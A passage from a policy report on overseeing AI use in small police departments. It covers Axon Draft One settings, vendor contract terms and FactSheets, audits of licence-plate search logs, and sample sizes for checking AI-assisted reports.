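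The third setting could make even a carefully written clause on human review ineffective. An officer whose role lacks permission to watch the video can generate, read and sign a report, but cannot make the comparison with the video that the policy requires.

A related setting deletes stored drafts along with the video they came from. If a department keeps video for two years and reports for ten, the drafts will disappear eight years too early. Axon warns customers about this, but only at the end of its guide.

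Other settings encourage officers to read the draft. A department can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must remove before they can use the text. It can also require officers to change a minimum share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the lowest threshold by swapping two paragraphs. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that the planted errors are unlike those AI tends to make, so removing them may not show that an officer would catch a real one.

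Before Draft One generates a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. The software records that the officer added something but not what they added. If the stored draft contains a fact that isn't in the recording, a later reader can't tell whether it came from the officer or the AI. A department can avoid this by telling officers to add their own observations after the draft is stored.

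Vendors' defaults can also end up in policies. Bozeman's disclosure statement and Axon's standard statement share a phrase about an officer's recollection, so Bozeman probably took it from Axon's software.

A chief can do most of this in an hour by checking the settings page against the policy, and can repeat the check every six months. The template's author could supply a one-page list of settings for each common product, showing which clauses depend on each setting.

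### Contracts

A software update may change a setting or add a feature, so the buyer also needs rights against the vendor. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement is a standard addendum to a purchase contract. According to the Coalition, it has ten provisions on subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and auditing. It also requires the vendor to complete the Coalition's AI FactSheet and keep it up to date.

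The Washington, D.C., government has a similar addendum, printed in full in its *AI Procurement Handbook*, which lists the coalition among its resources. The vendor must give the city a way to monitor accuracy and override the system's output, and must cooperate with audits at no extra cost. When something goes wrong, the city can order the vendor to stop using the system and give it ten days to fix the problem. The vendor also attests that its FactSheet is accurate and promises to update it every year and within 30 days of any substantive change. This makes the vendor's claims about its product part of the contract, which may be the most useful term for a buyer who can't test the product.

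A town with six officers has much less bargaining power than Washington. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, warns in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic demands can delay negotiations or make them fail. A small agency can instead buy on terms that a bigger agency has already negotiated, which Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* helps agencies find.

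However, shared contracts may contain few provisions worth sharing. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Of these provisions, 77% were standard boilerplate and 5.3%, or about 200, dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting. That is fewer than one transparency provision per contract on average. A clerk should search a shared contract for the word "audit" before joining it.

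A small buyer can request a completed copy of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* at almost no cost. The FactSheet asks vendors what data they trained and tested the system on, how well it performs, what errors it makes and whether customers can stay on an older model. It also asks them to describe all configuration options and default settings. A vendor that answered honestly would tell a California chief that draft retention is off.

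Vendors often give poor answers on FactSheets. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy AI for government. They found that 21 sheets gave no performance results and 22 got the lowest possible score on training data. Vendors were better at explaining what their product was for, with 16 sheets getting the top score. Several interviewees saw the sheet as a way to attract customers, which the coalition encourages by publishing completed sheets in a searchable registry. The coalition mostly checks the sheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

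The researchers volunteered in the coalition and shared their findings with its leaders, so they had little reason to make the FactSheet look worse than it is. They still consider it useful for starting a conversation. A buyer can ask a follow-up question about each vague answer, as with these three replies from the sheets the researchers studied.

| Vendor's reply | What to ask next |
|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | What counted as a correct response, and can we run 50 of our own cases? |
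| Results "totally depend on the use case" | How did it perform for a customer of our size who uses it for the same job? |
| A "mandatory human review process" deals with bias | Who does the review, you or us, and how long does it take for each item? |

If the town can negotiate only a few terms, it should choose the ones that give it information or control it cannot get otherwise. The vendor should announce new AI features, leave them off until the town agrees to them, and export usage logs on request at no charge. It should also promise not to train its models on the town's data without written consent, as the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) recommends in its checklist for buyers. California police departments need that promise too, because SB 524 restricts what vendors may do with police data but lets them access it for "accuracy improvement" and "system refinement", which a vendor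 could interpret as including training.

None of this applies to a free chatbot, because an employee who clicks "accept" agrees to the vendor's standard terms. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 city employees, recommends that free tools go through the same review as paid ones. One city in the study makes this easier by keeping a list of approved tools that staff can use without further review.

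### Search logs

Licence plate readers provide the best evidence of what logs can reveal, because the systems record every search and many departments share their cameras. When an officer searches a shared network, the search also appears in the logs of other agencies on it. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on logs from the police in the small city of Danville, Illinois, which researchers had obtained through a public records request. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches by state and local police around the country that were for federal agencies or appeared to concern immigration.

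That August, the Illinois Secretary of State said an audit had found that the camera company Flock Safety was giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois licence plate data, in violation of state law. In November, EFF reported from an analysis of about 12 million searches that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and a state official made these discoveries. San Francisco's police are a welcome exception, because they found such searches in their own audit.

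Not every such search broke a rule. Illinois restricts the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement, but an officer in another state may have no similar rule. A department therefore has to check both its own officers' searches and other agencies' searches of its cameras.

Most of these findings depended on the reasons officers had typed for their searches. Officers who know that outsiders read the logs may just type "investigation", as some in Los Angeles did before the 2020 state audit. Requiring a case number is better, because a supervisor can then pick ten searches at random each month and check whether the case files explain them. Reading through the reasons is still worthwhile, because it takes about ten minutes and catches people who didn't realise they were breaking a rule.

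### How many reports to check

A small department can't check every AI-assisted report, but a random sample will probably catch a breach if breaches are common. If 10% of reports break the rule, the chance that 30 randomly chosen reports all comply is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so checking 30 will find at least one breach about 96% of the time.

| Share of reports that break the rule | Chance of finding at least one in 10 | In 30 | In 59 |
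|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | More than 99% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

These figures are for a department that writes far more reports than it checks. If it writes fewer, a sample of the same size is more likely to include one that breaks the rule. If four of 40 reports break the rule, checking 30 gives a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the four.

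They also assume that the checker notices every breach. The Carnegie Mellon results suggest this is too optimistic for factual errors. If the checker catches only half of the breaches, a 10% breach rate is effectively 5%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 falls to 79%. Missing disclosures and missing drafts are much easier to spot than factual errors.

A sample of 30 reports can reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If three of the 30 break the rule, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. That result is enough to justify more training, but the sample is too small to support a claim six months later that training has halved the rate.

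To draw a random sample, the department needs a list of its AI-assisted reports, which it may not have. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for such a list in 2025, they replied that they could not create one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from a four-month period with a keyword search, because it required a disclosure that named Draft One. A disclosure rule also helps auditors if every officer uses the same words. The search would miss a report if the officer deleted the disclosure, but Axon now offers a usage report that covers all users, and a sergeant can compare it with the search results. Neither list includes reports that officers wrote with an unapproved chatbot.

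For each report, the checker confirms that it includes the disclosure and that its first draft is on file, then compares a few factual statements with the video. Checking 30 reports at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, which a small department could spread over a year. Boulder's police department tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video, and Oklahoma City's compared them with reports officers had written.

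### Checking a whole state

A state can use the same arithmetic to check agencies. Suppose an auditor chooses 59 agencies at random and finds that all of them keep the drafts they should. If 5% of the state's agencies were failing, a clean result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% are failing. If one of the 59 fails, the upper limit rises to about 8%. An agency that refuses to answer should count as a failure, because otherwise the worst agencies would have a reason not to reply.

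Checking 59 agencies at four hours each takes 236 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. A state with 4,000 agencies would need the same sample size as one with 400. The check would miss most of the failing agencies, but legislators could use it to judge whether the law is working, which they couldn't do with California's 2020 audit of four chosen agencies.

A state auditor is best placed to audit agencies' use of AI, because it can demand records and doesn't depend on police for its income. But it may look at a subject once and not return to it for years. Insurers already audit some of the departments they cover, but they seldom publish what they find. Accreditation bodies review agencies regularly, but only those that volunteer. A regional office, such as a county IT department or an Ohio educational service centre, can help every member each year but usually can't force any of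 them to change. The best arrangement is probably for the state auditor to audit a sample of agencies every two or three years and publish the results, with regional offices helping agencies to fix the problems it finds.

### Who should carry which duty

The work described here takes a department of nine officers about 18.5 hours a year, which one sergeant could manage. Practice in finding errors takes 4.5 hours, two checks of the settings take 2, monthly checks of the logs take 2, and 30 reports take 10. The total excludes negotiating contracts and testing the software's accuracy, neither of which small departments should have to do alone.

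| Duty | Who is best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train officers, review reports, read the logs | The department | It knows the cases and has authority over the staff |
| Keep drafts and logs, and make them easy to export | The vendor | It can build this once for every customer |
| Set defaults that match the law | The vendor | It knows which state each customer is in |
| Test accuracy | The state or federal government | Error rates differ between products and types of report, and testing takes expertise |
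| Negotiate audit rights and data terms | The state or a group of agencies | A large buyer can refuse to sign |
| Check a random sample of agencies | The state | Only an outsider can produce a credible figure |

If 300 California departments used Draft One and each took an hour to find the retention setting, they would spend 300 hours on it. If one in five missed it, 60 would be breaking the law. Axon could instead turn the setting on by default for every customer in the state and ask each to confirm its retention period. SB 524 does not require Axon to do this, but the legislature could.
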